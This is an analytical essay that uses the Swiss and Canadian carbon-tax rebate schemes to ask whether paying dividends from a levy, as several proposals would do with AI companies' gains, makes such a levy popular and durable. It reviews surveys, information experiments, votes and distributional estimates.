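# Public support for redistributing AI gains and the lessons of carbon dividends

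## How a levy that pays a dividend works, and why it was expected to last

In public policy, a dividend is a regular payment of equal or nearly equal size to every resident or citizen. The money comes either from a publicly owned fund or from a levy, which is any compulsory charge, whether the law calls it a tax, a fee or a transfer of shares. Several 2026 proposals would pay dividends with money raised from AI companies. Carbon taxes are the closest tested precedent, because a few governments have returned the revenue to their populations as equal or nearly equal payments. Their experience can help show whether the promise of a payment makes a levy popular and keeps it in place once a legislature has passed it.

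"AI gains" means the extra income and wealth that go to the companies that build and run AI systems, and to their shareholders, as AI takes over work that people now do for wages. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out that modern governments rely mainly on taxes on labour income, so revenue could shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest. The public can capture some of the gains in three main ways. A government can tax AI companies' profits or the use of their products, for instance by charging for each token, the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes. The public can own shares through a public wealth fund, whose returns may pay for dividends or public spending. Or the companies can sign a windfall clause, a voluntary pledge to share exceptional profits. Korinek and Lockwood see shareholding and pledges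 partly as insurance, since they yield little if AI stalls and a great deal if it transforms the economy.

### From a price per tonne to an equal payment

Under a carbon tax with a dividend, the government sets a price on each tonne of carbon dioxide and collects it from companies, typically those that sell fuel. The companies then raise their prices, so petrol, heating and electricity become more expensive. Most other goods do too, though less visibly. The increases are roughly in proportion to the emissions each product causes. The government pays everyone an equal share of the revenue. A dividend is called a rebate when its recipients also pay the levy that funds it.

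What a person has left after both the payment and the higher prices is the net gain:

net gain = (total revenue ÷ number of people) − (levy rate × own emissions)

"Own emissions" includes the emissions from making the things a person buys. If companies pass the whole levy on to their customers, and the government pays out everything it collects, then total revenue is the levy rate times everybody's emissions, and the formula shortens:

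net gain = levy rate × (average emissions − own emissions)

Anyone who emits less than the average comes out ahead. The levy rate only settles by how much.

Three hypothetical one-person households emit 5, 10 and 15 tonnes a year and pay a levy of $50 per tonne. Together they pay $1,500, and each gets $500 back. The low emitter gains $250, the high emitter loses $250, and the middle household, which emits the average amount, breaks even. The high emitter then starts flying long-haul and heating a second house, which raises its emissions to 24 tonnes, while the other two households' emissions stay the same. The total collected rises to $1,950 and each household's dividend to $650.

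| Household | Emissions per year | Cost of the levy | Dividend | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 tonnes | $250 | $650 | +$400 |
| Middle | 10 tonnes | $500 | $650 | +$150 |
| High | 24 tonnes | $1,200 | $650 | −$550 |

The middle household still emits 10 tonnes, but it now gains $150 because the average has risen to 13. Real consumption tends to be uneven in the same way. A minority of heavy consumers raises the average above what the typical household emits, so most households gain.

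Estimates for the United States show the same pattern. In *The Role of Rebates in Public Support for Carbon Taxes*, Fremstad, Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) combined household spending data with a model of how carbon costs spread through the economy. They found that at $230 per tonne, a high rate, a household of three would receive $559 a month. Higher prices would cost the average household in the poorest fifth of the population $302 a month, the median household $507, and the average household in the richest fifth $799. The first two would therefore gain about $257 and $52 a month, while the third would lose about $240. Without the rebate, the tax would take 15 percent of income in the bottom fifth and 4.6 percent in the top fifth. These figures cover only household finances, not health, climate or wider economic effects.

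The median household gains so little that a fairly small error could make it believe it was losing money. It would only have to overestimate its costs by 11 percent or underestimate its rebate by a tenth.

The payment leaves the incentive to emit less almost intact. If the middle household cuts a tonne, it saves $50, and in a country of millions its dividend drops by far less than a cent. But the gains depend on the government paying out the whole pool. If it kept a third of the $1,950 for other purposes, each dividend would fall to $433 and the middle household would go from gaining $150 to losing $67. The pool also shrinks as people burn less fuel, unless the government keeps raising the rate.

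### Why economists and campaigners expected dividends to work

A carbon tax is hard to sell because its costs appear immediately on fuel bills, while the benefit of a more stable climate comes much later and largely to other people. Ted Halstead, who campaigned for a US carbon tax with the former Republican secretaries of state James Baker and George Shultz, blamed the tax's unpopularity mainly on this lack of short-term benefits. In *How a Capitalist Should Tackle Climate Change* (2017), he proposed returning all the money it raised directly to the people.

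Many economists took up the idea. Baker and Shultz's group, the Climate Leadership Council, organised the *Economists’ Statement on Carbon Dividends*, which the *Wall Street Journal* published on 17 January 2019. The original signatories included 28 Nobel laureates and four former chairs of the US Federal Reserve, and thousands of other economists later added their names. They called for a carbon tax that would rise every year until the country met its emissions goals and would replace less efficient regulations, with a border adjustment to protect American firms from competitors in countries without such a tax. They wanted all the revenue returned to citizens in equal lump sums "to maximize the fairness and political viability" of the tax. They expected most families, including the most vulnerable, to receive more than they paid in higher energy prices. Janet Yellen, one of the former Federal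 Reserve chairs, called carbon dividends the most "cost-effective, equitable and politically-viable climate solution", according to the Washington Examiner's *Top economists of both parties endorse carbon tax and dividend*.

Economists can calculate who gains from a rebate, but its political viability is a forecast, and they did not all share that forecast or treat the dividend as settled doctrine. Kaufman (2019), in *Leading Economists Offer 5 Carbon Tax Recommendations*, counted only three and a half of the five recommendations as basic principles of economics. In Stand-Up Economist's *Why I’m not signing the economists’ statement on carbon dividends*, an economist agreed with the vast majority of the statement but declined to sign because of the sentence on equal rebates. That June, the European Association of Environmental and Resource Economists (EAERE) drew up the *Economists’ Statement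 on Carbon Pricing*, which called for a rising carbon price in much the same words but suggested using the revenue to support innovation and to help with the price's social and distributional effects. It also appealed to fairness and political viability, but did not call for equal payments.

The hope that a dividend would also protect the tax after it was enacted has a basis in political science research on policy feedback, the way an existing policy creates, or fails to create, supporters who later defend it. Paul Pierson's 1993 article *When Effect Becomes Cause* describes two mechanisms. Policies give people resources and incentives, which give them something to lose. They also provide information and cues that shape people's view of what government does and for whom. The usual example is Social Security, the US public pension. It gave older Americans income, free time and a shared interest,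 and when politicians proposed cuts in the 1980s and 1990s, older people wrote to their representatives in large numbers and helped defeat the cuts.

For carbon, the reasoning is that a family receiving several hundred dollars a month would resist a government that wanted to cancel the tax. Fremstad and colleagues describe the expectation that the public might mobilise to defend the carbon price, or even press for a higher one, to keep the benefits. Because everyone receives the payment, its potential defenders are in every party and region.

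But the levy has feedback effects too. Drivers face the cost at every fill-up, and opponents of the tax can keep reminding them of it. A rebate has to compete with that, so how it is paid matters. Pierson argued that a benefit can influence the general public only if people notice some outcome in their own lives (visibility) and can connect it to something the government did (traceability).

In *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, Hamel tested the second condition on two American job programmes of the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid workers directly, whereas the Public Works Administration subsidised jobs with private employers. The directly paid jobs increased the vote for the Democratic Party, which had enacted both programmes, while the subsidised jobs had no discernible effect on voting. A job in the Depression mattered far more to a family than a carbon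 rebate would today, so a rebate would probably affect votes less. The comparison is still unusually clean, because both programmes provided employment and differed mainly in who visibly paid for it.

### Benefits that people do not notice

Suzanne Mettler, a political scientist at Cornell University, has studied what happens when benefits fail Pierson's conditions. Mettler and Koch (2012), in *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?*, analysed a 2008 national survey of Americans. Interviewers began with a general question, and 57 percent of respondents answered that they had never used a "government social program". Interviewers then asked about each of 21 specific federal programmes. About 95 percent of the people who had said no had used at least one of them, and on average they had used nearly four.

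How often people denied having used a social programme varied a good deal with the type of benefit. Good Authority's *The invisible American welfare state* (2011), citing Mettler's research, reports that 60 percent of people who had deducted mortgage interest from their taxes said they had never used one. The share was 47 percent among those who had claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a wage supplement for low earners that comes through the tax return, and 25 percent among food stamp recipients.

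In *Invisibility and Policy Design*, Mettler argues that people overlook government benefits because of how the programmes are designed, and rejects some readers' interpretation that Americans are ignorant. People who must deal with a government office repeatedly to get a benefit know where it comes from. When the benefit is a lower tax bill, or a subsidy to a private insurer or employer, they can easily suppose that only the market is at work. Mettler calls these hidden benefits "the submerged state". In Mettler and Koch's view, income alone does not explain the pattern, since the Earned Income Tax Credit goes to people on low incomes and nearly half of them still don't recognise it as a government benefit. In their statistical models, people who had used a larger number of direct programmes were more likely to answer yes to the opening question, while those who had used a larger number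 of submerged ones were more likely to answer no.

However, the survey measures whether people say they have used a social programme, which is narrower than whether they notice the money. In the same figures, 44 percent of Social Security recipients denied having used a social programme, though the government pays them directly and they defend the payments fiercely. Many presumably know about the cheque but dislike calling it a social programme. Mettler and Koch explain that the Roosevelt administration deliberately modelled Social Security on private insurance, with contributions out of wages, so that people would regard it as an earned right, and they think this has helped it to last. People can apparently become loyal defenders of a payment without thinking of it as government help, provided they believe it belongs to them.

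Political outlook also matters. Among people with the same history of using programmes, Mettler and Koch's model gives extreme conservatives a 31 percent chance of answering yes and extreme liberals a 54 percent chance. Political scientists call this motivated reasoning. People accept or reject facts according to whether they fit a view they already hold, so better delivery would not necessarily change their answers.

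The warning about design was justified for carbon rebates. Switzerland pays its rebate as a discount on health insurance, and Canada at first paid its rebate through tax returns. The 2035 Initiative's *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing* reports that people in both countries underestimated how much they received.

### Awareness, support and durability

The argument for dividends assumes that people will know about the payment, that knowing about it will make them like the levy, and that a levy people like will survive. Each of these assumptions can be wrong on its own, and researchers need different evidence to test each one.

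Awareness means knowing that the payment exists, roughly how large it is, and which levy it comes from. Surveys measure it by asking people what they receive and comparing the answers with the official amounts. Someone may well see the deposit in their bank account without knowing that it comes from a carbon tax.

Support is the share of people who say they favour a policy, or their average score on a survey scale. To test whether awareness changes support, researchers often use an information treatment, in which they tell a random part of the sample a fact, such as the true size of their household's rebate, and compare that group's answers with those of the rest. This isolates the effect of learning the fact, but usually only within minutes of reading it, so it is a weaker guide to the effect of years of regular payments. The effect can also be negative, since people who learn the exact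 amount may decide it is too small to cover the cost.

A scheme is durable if it keeps its levy, its payment and the size of both through elections and budget crises. The evidence for this has to come from laws and budgets, not opinion polls. A minority who vote on the issue alone can end a scheme that most people mildly like, and an unpopular levy can survive for years because the treasury needs the money. A government short of cash may also stop the payment but keep collecting the tax, or keep both and let inflation reduce the payment's value.

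## Switzerland: a carbon rebate inside the health insurance bill

Switzerland has charged a levy on the carbon dioxide from heating oil, natural gas and coal since 2008, and has paid part of the money back to every resident since 2010. Residents have therefore had plenty of time to come to value the rebate, if receiving it every year is enough to make them do so.

The Federal Office for the Environment (FOEN, or BAFU in German) oversees the scheme. The levy is 120 Swiss francs (CHF) per tonne and raises about CHF 1.2 billion a year. Petrol and diesel are exempt. According to FOEN's *CO₂ levy for private individuals* (2025), a third of the revenue goes to cutting emissions from buildings, to renewable energy and to a fund for innovative companies. The government returns the other two-thirds to residents and firms, in proportion to how much of the levy each group has paid. Every resident, including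 children, gets the same amount, while firms are paid according to their payroll. In 2020, about 44 percent of the revenue went to individuals and 26 percent to firms, according to Handelszeitung's *CO2-Abgabe* (2020).

Health insurers pay out the residents' share. Basic health insurance is compulsory in Switzerland, so the insurers have the most up-to-date list of who lives there. They deduct each person's rebate from the premium and state the amount when they announce the premium for the year. This is cheap to run. Insurers receive 30 centimes per person for the work, according to BAFU's *Rückverteilung der CO2-Abgabe* (2025).

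Paying the rebate through health insurance bills does badly on both of Pierson's conditions, visibility and traceability. In 2019 the carbon rebate was CHF 5.35 a month, a small deduction from a large bill with no obvious connection to heating. Insurers also combine it with the proceeds of a separate levy on solvents, which brought the total that year to CHF 6.40 a month. Even someone who noticed the discount could not tell how much of it came from carbon.

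The rebate is also modest. Because the state keeps a third of the revenue, residents receive more than they pay only if their heating emissions are below roughly two-thirds of the average. In 2019 the levy added about 25 centimes to a litre of heating oil. A family of four received about CHF 257 over the year, enough to cover the levy on some 1,030 litres. A family that burned 2,000 litres lost about CHF 243, leaving aside any subsidy it might have received for insulation or a new heating system.

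### What residents knew about it

Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues surveyed 1,050 Swiss residents online in December 2019, almost ten years after the first payment, for *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022). Only 12 percent knew that the revenue went back to the public. About 85 percent did not know that the levy gave them a discount on their health insurance. When asked how large the rebate was, 13 percent chose the right range, CHF 3 to 10 a month, and some of them were probably guessing.

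The 12 percent figure may slightly understate awareness of the rebate. The question was about where *most* of the revenue went, so respondents who knew about the rebate but thought subsidies took the larger share would have answered wrongly. That mistake would have been understandable, since individuals got less than half of the money. The question about the insurance discount does not have this problem, and its result is nearly the same.

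The sample came from every canton and roughly matched the population in age, gender and language. It had too few of the oldest and least educated residents, and the researchers did not offer the survey in Italian. Correcting these gaps could not plausibly raise awareness of the rebate from 15 percent to a majority, and earlier Swiss surveys also found that few people knew about it.

Unlike Mettler and Koch's opening question about social programmes, the Swiss survey asked about the money itself, which leaves much less room for dispute over what counts as a social programme.

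### Showing people their own insurance form

Because so few people knew about the rebate, the researchers could test how learning about it affected them. They asked a random half of the respondents to leave the computer, find their latest health insurance form and report the size of the rebate. Everyone in this group then saw a sample form with the amount highlighted, whether or not they had found their own. The other half got neither the request nor the sample form.

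Both groups then rated the existing levy on a four-point scale. The researchers also asked each person about one of two possible increases, again chosen at random. The small increase would have raised the levy on a litre of heating oil from 25 to 28 centimes, and the large one to 40 centimes. The table shows how much higher the informed group's average support was. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly the range of effects compatible with the data), calculated from the paper's standard errors.

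| Question | Difference in support | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Existing levy | +0.19 points | 0.07 to 0.31 |
| Small increase | +0.06 points | −0.13 to 0.25 |
| Large increase | +0.11 points | −0.07 to 0.30 |

Support for the existing levy rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, as it would if about one person in five moved up one step on the scale and the rest did not change their answers. The increase appeared among supporters of left-wing and right-wing parties but not among those of centre parties. In the Canadian half of the study, similar information did not raise support.

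Neither effect on support for a higher levy was statistically significant, and Mildenberger and colleagues conclude that learning about the rebate did not increase support for even a small rise. But each question about a higher levy went to only half the sample, so the estimates are imprecise, and both intervals include 0.19. The information may have raised support for a higher levy as much as it did for the existing one, or not at all.

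Random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the 0.19 points to the treatment. But the treatment was information about a payment that the control group was also receiving, so the experiment cannot show whether the levy would be less popular without a rebate, or more popular if the money arrived as a cheque. The researchers call it a "second-best approximation" to varying the payment itself.

Like other information treatments, the experiment is also a weak guide to what years of clearly labelled payments would do. Respondents saw only the benefit, not what the levy had cost them. The net gain depends on both, and opponents of a levy talk about the cost.

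The 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study recommends that governments make rebates more visible. The Swiss result gives that advice a little support. Respondents who had the form in hand and the figure highlighted were about as well informed about the rebate as anyone is likely to be, and the average gain was still modest. The small sum may be one reason, but the experiment showed people their actual rebate, so it did not test how they would have reacted to CHF 50 a month.

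### The vote of June 2021

Eighteen months after the survey, on 13 June 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a complete revision of the CO2 Act, the law behind the scheme. The revision, which Parliament had passed, would have raised both the levy and the rebate. Opponents had campaigned hard on the costs.

The law contained many measures besides the rebate, so the vote was not a clean test of support for the rebate itself. According to an overview of the law's effects on households in Organisator (2021), these measures included tighter emission targets for new vehicles and a climate fund that would pay for building renovation, charging stations and public transport. The burden would also vary widely between households, according to the same overview, depending on how they heated and what equipment they had.

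The state would also have kept a larger share of the money. In June 2020, with the bill still before parliament, Handelszeitung expected annual revenue to rise from about CHF 1.1 billion to between 2 and 2.5 billion, with around 1 billion going to the climate fund. On those figures, residents and firms would have received more in total, but the share withheld would have risen from about a third to between 40 and 50 percent.

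Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that people who receive a rebate will defend it. After more than a decade of payments, most of those who voted rejected a proposal that would have increased the payments. If 85 percent of residents were still unaware of the discount, few can have seen the vote as a choice about larger rebates. Mildenberger and colleagues also warn that surveys can overstate support for a policy that voters would have to pay for, as they say polls did before an earlier Swiss vote on a carbon tax.

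### The levy went up and the rebate went down

When Swiss voters reject a revised law, the old one normally stays in force. The levy and the rebate therefore continued, and in 2022, the year after the vote, the levy rose from CHF 96 to CHF 120 per tonne under the existing rules. Other climate measures in the old law were due to expire. According to Année Politique Suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics, a parliamentary committee proposed extending the main ones until the end of 2024 to allow time for a new bill. A more modest revision of the CO2 Act took effect at the start of 2025 and left the levy at CHF 120.

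The table shows the scheme over these years, using BAFU's figures. The third column includes money from the solvent levy. The last column estimates the carbon part from the amount each levy contributed.

| Year | Levy per tonne | Paid per person, both levies | Carbon part per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | CHF 36 | CHF 48.60 | CHF 2.70 |
| 2016 | CHF 84 | CHF 62.40 | CHF 4.10 |
| 2019 | CHF 96 | CHF 76.80 | CHF 5.35 |
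| 2022 | CHF 120 | CHF 88.20 | CHF 6.25 |
| 2023 | CHF 120 | CHF 61.20 | CHF 4.35 |
| 2026 | CHF 120 | CHF 61.80 | CHF 4.15 |

Between 2019 and 2026 the levy rose by 25 percent, while the carbon part of the rebate fell by about 22 percent. The sharpest drop came in 2023, mainly because of an accounting change. Federal auditors had recommended changing how the government assigned refunds of the levy to particular years, and to do this the government set aside about CHF 134 million that would otherwise have gone to residents. The set-aside happened only once, but the payment did not recover. In 2024 the government had to correct for overestimating the levy's revenue two years earlier.

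Unspent money also increased some of the earlier rebates. From 2018 the government returned whatever the buildings programme did not spend, but under the law in force since 2025 it returns only the part above CHF 150 million. Each of these changes has a technical explanation, and none was a decision to abolish the rebate or openly cut it, but residents now pay a higher levy and receive a smaller rebate.

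Some politicians want to make the rebate easier to see. In March 2024 the National Council, the lower house of parliament, asked the government to look into replacing the insurance discount with a payment to every household at least once a year. According to The Swiss Times' *Federal Council examines new method for refunding the CO2 tax* (2024), the committee behind the request argued that acceptance of such levies is low because much of the population does not understand the discount or even recognise it. The government agreed to examine the idea but said it would have to weigh greater transparency against higher administrative costs. In November 2025 WWF Schweiz's *Klimapolitik* also called for a visible rebate of part of the revenue, together with a higher levy. In 2026 the money still came as a discount on the insurance premium, according to a customer leaflet from the insurer EGK.

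### Few friends, but perhaps few enemies

The committee's view that a rebate nobody notices wins no support is the usual reading of the Swiss case. The survey supports the claim that the rebate goes unnoticed, and the 2021 vote is at least consistent with the claim that it therefore wins no support. The fall in the rebate after 2022 also fits, since people are unlikely to defend a payment they do not know they get. It is uncertain how many supporters a more visible rebate would win, though the experiment suggests perhaps a few.

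But the scheme has lasted. Its levy is ten times what it was in 2008, and it has survived a lost referendum and a new law. One possible explanation is that a scheme people barely notice provokes little opposition. The amounts are small, and drivers do not pay the levy at the petrol station. People who buy heating oil can see it on the invoice, but tenants who pay for heating with their rent may never look at one. On this view, the 2021 vote was dangerous because it drew the whole country's attention to the costs of climate policy for months. The 2022 increase went through without such a campaign.

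This explanation fits the facts, but nobody has tested it, and others fit equally well. Swiss referendums protect existing laws, even conspicuous ones, because a No to a new law usually leaves the old one in place. Firms in certain industries can avoid the levy if they commit to cutting their emissions, which removes some of the opponents with the strongest reasons to fight it. The third of the revenue that residents do not get back pays for building renovation and new technology, which gives property owners and companies reasons to support the scheme that do not depend on the rebate. They may well be its most attentive supporters.

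Low visibility may help a levy survive at its present level but also make it hard to win a vote for a higher levy or to stop the payment from shrinking. A yearly payment into people's bank accounts would remind them of both the rebate and the levy. The Swiss experiment does not show which reminder would matter more, because it showed people only the rebate.

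## Canada: the carbon rebate of 2019 to 2025 and its repeal

Canada's federal carbon charge had a much bigger rebate and far more determined opponents than the Swiss levy. It took effect in April 2019 and covered petrol as well as heating fuel, so drivers paid it every time they filled up. The government returned most of the money to households, and the Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that about 80 percent of them got back more than they paid. The Liberal Party, which had introduced the scheme, abolished it in 2025.

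### The charge and the rebate

The charge started at CAN$20 per tonne of carbon dioxide and rose to CAN$50 by 2022. In December 2020 Justin Trudeau's government announced further yearly increases that would have brought the charge to CAN$170 by 2030. It had reached CAN$80 when the scheme ended.

Provinces could run their own carbon pricing if it was strict enough. The federal charge applied in provinces that did not do so or that asked for it. It covered four provinces with over half of Canada's population by early 2022, and every province except Quebec and British Columbia from July 2023. Large industrial emitters paid under a separate system.

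The size of the rebate depended on the province and on the number of adults and children in the household, but not on income. Because the government returned the money to the province it came from, people in high-emission provinces received more. For 2024-25, a family of four was due CAN$1,800 in Alberta, CAN$1,120 in Ontario and CAN$760 in New Brunswick, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Government announces Canada Carbon Rebate amounts for 2024-25* (2024). Rural households received an extra 10 percent, later 20 percent, because they have to travel further, with fewer alternatives to driving.

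The government changed the rebate's payment method and name. The dates in the table come from the Government of Canada's *What changed* (2025) and The Globe and Mail's *Carbon pricing needs a makeover*.

| Period | How the money arrived | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | Once a year, as a credit on the income tax return | Climate Action Incentive |
| July 2022 to January 2024 | Every three months, by direct deposit or cheque | Climate Action Incentive Payment |
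| April 2024 to April 2025 | Every three months, by direct deposit or cheque | Canada Carbon Rebate |

The tax credit was hard to notice and even harder to trace, because it went to one adult per household and was one line among many on the return. The quarterly deposits were easier to see, but as The Globe and Mail's article pointed out, households could hardly recognise the rebate if they did not know what "CAIP" or "CAI" meant. On 14 February 2024, ministers announced a new name that mentioned carbon, but they could only encourage banks to print it on statements. CTV News' *Liberals rebrand Canada's carbon tax rebate* noted that nothing else about the scheme had changed.

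### What people thought they received

Mildenberger and colleagues, who ran the Swiss survey, also followed a panel of Canadians through the scheme's first year. In February 2019, before the charge began, they surveyed 3,313 people in five provinces. Ontario and Saskatchewan were about to get the federal charge and rebate, while Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec had their own carbon pricing. The researchers surveyed the same people again in April, after the charge took effect, and in July, when more than 96 percent had filed the tax return that delivered the rebate. Two more rounds followed in November, after a federal election in which carbon pricing was a prominent issue, and in May 2020. Of the original respondents, 899 answered all five surveys.

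Losing almost three-quarters of the panel could have skewed the results if, for example, people who disliked the charge had dropped out faster. The researchers found no systematic demographic differences between those who left and those who stayed. Repeated questions about carbon pricing might also have made the panel unusually well informed, so the researchers surveyed about 250 new people in each of the second, third and fourth waves. They found no sign of this effect when they looked at the newcomers' answers.

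In July 2019 the researchers asked people whether they had received a climate-related benefit with their tax return, and how much it was.

| | Ontario | Saskatchewan |
|---|---|---|
| True average rebate | CAN$217 | CAN$444 |
| Average estimate, all respondents | CAN$149 | CAN$268 |
| Share who knew they had received a rebate | 55% | 75% |
| Average estimate among those who knew | CAN$198 | CAN$315 |

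Much of Ontario's underestimate came from people who did not know about the rebate. The average guess there was CAN$68 too low, but people who knew they had received a rebate guessed only CAN$19, or 9 percent, too low. If everyone had guessed as well as they did, the gap would have shrunk by almost three-quarters. In Saskatchewan, the gap would have shrunk by only about a quarter. Most people there knew about the rebate but still guessed 29 percent too low.

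The averages make people look better informed than they were, because high and low guesses partly cancel out. Only 24 percent of respondents in Ontario and 19 percent in Saskatchewan guessed within CAN$100 of their own household's rebate. In the three provinces without the federal rebate, where the right answer was zero, the average guess was between CAN$54 and CAN$83.

Party loyalty also affected the guesses. In both rebate provinces, people who consistently said they would vote for the Conservatives, who opposed the charge, guessed lower amounts. Telling people that the rebate existed might therefore have corrected much of the error in Ontario but less in Saskatchewan.

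### Support in the first year

The rebate had little effect on support for carbon pricing. In Ontario, support in May 2020 was within two percentage points of its level before the charge began. In Saskatchewan, it rose until the fourth survey and then fell, ending five points up at 32 percent. Only 193 people in Ontario and 161 in Saskatchewan completed the last survey, so each province's result has a margin of error of about seven points. The surveys could easily have missed a small gain, but probably not one as large as campaigners for dividends had hoped for.

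Partway through the study, a new provincial government in Alberta repealed the province's carbon tax, which had no universal rebate, and the federal government announced that it would impose its own charge and rebate there. Support in Alberta continued to move roughly in parallel with support elsewhere. This comparison is a further check, but only on the promise of a rebate, because the panel ended before Albertans received any money.

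Support for carbon pricing differed far more by party than by province or payment. By the last survey wave, 75 percent of Liberal supporters in Ontario and 81 percent in Saskatchewan backed it, compared with 32 and 13 percent of Conservative supporters. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for whether people drove to work alone, a rough measure of how much the charge would cost them.

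### A tax form with the true amount

In the fourth wave, the researchers tested whether better information would help. They calculated the true household rebate for each of the 605 respondents from Ontario and Saskatchewan, using province, marital status, number of children and location. They then showed a random half of the respondents a mock-up of their own tax return with that amount prominently displayed.

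People who saw the form raised their estimates of the rebate, so at least some of them took in the number. But their average support for carbon pricing, on a four-point scale, was 0.03 points lower than the control group's (standard error 0.11, 95 percent interval −0.24 to +0.17).

By the usual statistical standard, this rules out an increase of more than about 0.17 points, equivalent to one person in six moving up one step, but not a smaller increase. An experiment this precise would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30 points, but less than a one-in-three chance of detecting one of 0.15 points.

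Information may have had the same effect in Switzerland and Canada. The Swiss experiment's gain of 0.19 points falls just outside the Canadian interval, but the two estimates differ by 0.22 points, and the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from −0.02 to 0.46, which includes zero.

The form also made people more likely to think they were losing money. On a scale from −1 to 1, belief that the rebate was enough to cover what they paid fell by 0.14 points on average, and by 0.21 among Conservative supporters. Most of these people were gaining, at least in cash, but the exact amount may have looked too small to some. The larger drop among Conservative supporters also fits motivated reasoning, which researchers later measured more directly in France.

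The evidence for this second result is weak, however. The 95 percent interval, from −0.27 to −0.01, barely excludes zero, and the researchers examined several outcomes and party groups, which makes it more likely that one would appear significant by chance. The experiment is better evidence that the form failed to produce a large gain in support than that it caused a backlash.

### Support falls in 2023

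After the panel ended, the charge and the rebate both kept rising. The government's tracking surveys, quoted in the OECD's *Exploring Opportunities to Increase Canadians’ Awareness and Understanding*, found 65 percent in favour of carbon pricing in December 2021 and 63 percent in December 2022, but only 46 percent by October 2023.

The fall came after the government had moved to quarterly payments, and during a campaign against the charge. Pierre Poilievre, Conservative leader since 2022, promised to "axe the tax" and blamed the charge for rising food and fuel prices. Ontario's Conservative government had earlier made petrol stations display stickers with the cost of the charge. The stickers did not mention the rebate, according to *Post-Mortem on the Loss of the Carbon Rebate* by Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada, a volunteer group that had campaigned for the scheme.

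On 26 October 2023 the government tried to relieve some of the pressure by suspending the charge on heating oil and doubling the rural supplement. Heating oil is much more common in Atlantic Canada than elsewhere, where most homes use gas and continued to pay. Only 3 percent of Canadian homes benefited, according to EnergyNow's *Poll* (2023). It also reported a Leger poll, commissioned by the Canadian Taxpayers Federation, an anti-tax group, in which 57 percent wanted the charge taken off everyone's heating. Saskatchewan's government then stopped handing over the charge on home heating, in breach of federal law, and 58 percent of people in the province thought it was right to do so.

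The exemption weakened the government's argument that the rebate already left most families better off, because it was hard to explain why families who heated with oil needed a further break. It also reduced revenue, so the government had to adjust the rebates in the three provinces where oil heating was most common. Most of the fall in support had come earlier, so the exemption was more a response to the charge's unpopularity than a cause of it.

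The new name followed in February 2024. Ministers had acknowledged for months that they had explained the scheme badly, as Rabson (2024), in *Liberals rebrand carbon-price rebates*, reported, and in January fewer than half of the people eligible for the rebate believed that they received it. That March, Angus Reid Institute's *Raise, pause, abolish?* (2024) found some improvement on its poll of the previous November:

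| | November 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people who were certain their household had not received a rebate or believed it had not | 25% | 17% |
| People who said they got back more than they paid | 14% | 19% |
| People who wanted the charge to rise as planned | 15% | 22% |

The pollsters suggested that the new name might have helped. But they ran the survey from 20 to 22 March, and according to the Government of Canada's *Climate action incentive payment (CAIP)*, the first payment under the new name was not due until 15 April. The label on bank statements therefore cannot explain the change, though publicity about the new name or the wider debate over the charge that spring might. Even so, 40 percent still wanted to abolish the charge, almost twice as many as wanted it to rise.

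### The dispute over who lost money

The government said eight out of ten families got back more than they paid, while Poilievre said the charge made most families poorer. Both could cite the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who analyses the public finances for Parliament.

The office published two sets of estimates. Its "fiscal" estimate subtracts what a household pays through the charge, including the sales tax on it and the higher prices of other goods, from what the household receives as a rebate. Its "economic" estimate also subtracts the wages and investment income that households lose because the charge slows some parts of the economy. In *A Distributional Analysis of the Federal Fuel Charge* (Ammar and Laurin, 2024), the office used a government model in which the charge lowers labour income in the covered provinces by 1.4 percent and capital income by 2.3 percent in 2030.

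Including lost income reverses the result for the average household in every province. The table shows these estimates for 2030-31, when the charge would have been CAN$170. It also shows a recalculation for 2024-25 from *What Will We Gain from Axing the Tax?* (Shiell, 2025), by a University of Ottawa economist. A plus sign means a net gain.

| Province | Average household, 2030-31, cash only | Average household, 2030-31, with lost income | Median household, 2024-25, with lost income |
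|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta | +CAN$725 | −CAN$697 | +CAN$49 |
| Saskatchewan | +CAN$1,205 | −CAN$894 | +CAN$163 |
| Manitoba | +CAN$537 | −CAN$693 | +CAN$68 |
| Ontario | +CAN$331 | −CAN$903 | −CAN$249 |
| New Brunswick | +CAN$241 | −CAN$457 | −CAN$82 |
| Nova Scotia | +CAN$313 | −CAN$580 | −CAN$11 |
| Prince Edward Island | +CAN$204 | −CAN$575 | −CAN$52 |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | +CAN$713 | −CAN$652 | −CAN$53 |

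The average household came out ahead in cash because companies also paid the charge, partly on goods they made for foreign customers, and 93 percent of all the revenue went to Canadian households.

In April 2024 the office acknowledged that the economic estimates in its 2022 and 2023 reports had accidentally included the effects of industrial carbon pricing as well as those of the household charge. The income losses in its corrected report of October 2024 were roughly 40 percent smaller than in the 2022 report, though the two are not strictly comparable. The head of the office, Yves Giroux, told Global News that the overall conclusion still held. Both sides presented the new figures as proof that they had been right, according to CTV News' *Poilievre, Guilbeault claim victory after federal budget watchdog's updated carbon tax report*.

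Shiell objects to the way the office presented its results. The main tables covered only 2030-31, when the charge would have been more than twice what voters were paying, and an appendix gave the figures for earlier years. The office also reported averages for each fifth of the population, which a few very rich households can distort. In Saskatchewan in 2024-25, a household with the average income of the richest fifth lost CAN$2,080, but one with that group's median income lost CAN$1,419. Shiell estimated the median figures by drawing straight lines between the office's five averages, so they are approximate.

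From these figures, Shiell concludes that the scheme left at least half of households better off in four of the eight provinces. The four include Nova Scotia, where the median household lost CAN$11, because Shiell treats that loss as a tie. Ontario has about 60 percent of the people in the eight provinces, and its median household lost CAN$249, about 0.3 percent of its income. So slightly more than half of households across the eight provinces probably lost money that year, even on Shiell's analysis. Most of the losses were small, and the poorest fifth gained in every province.

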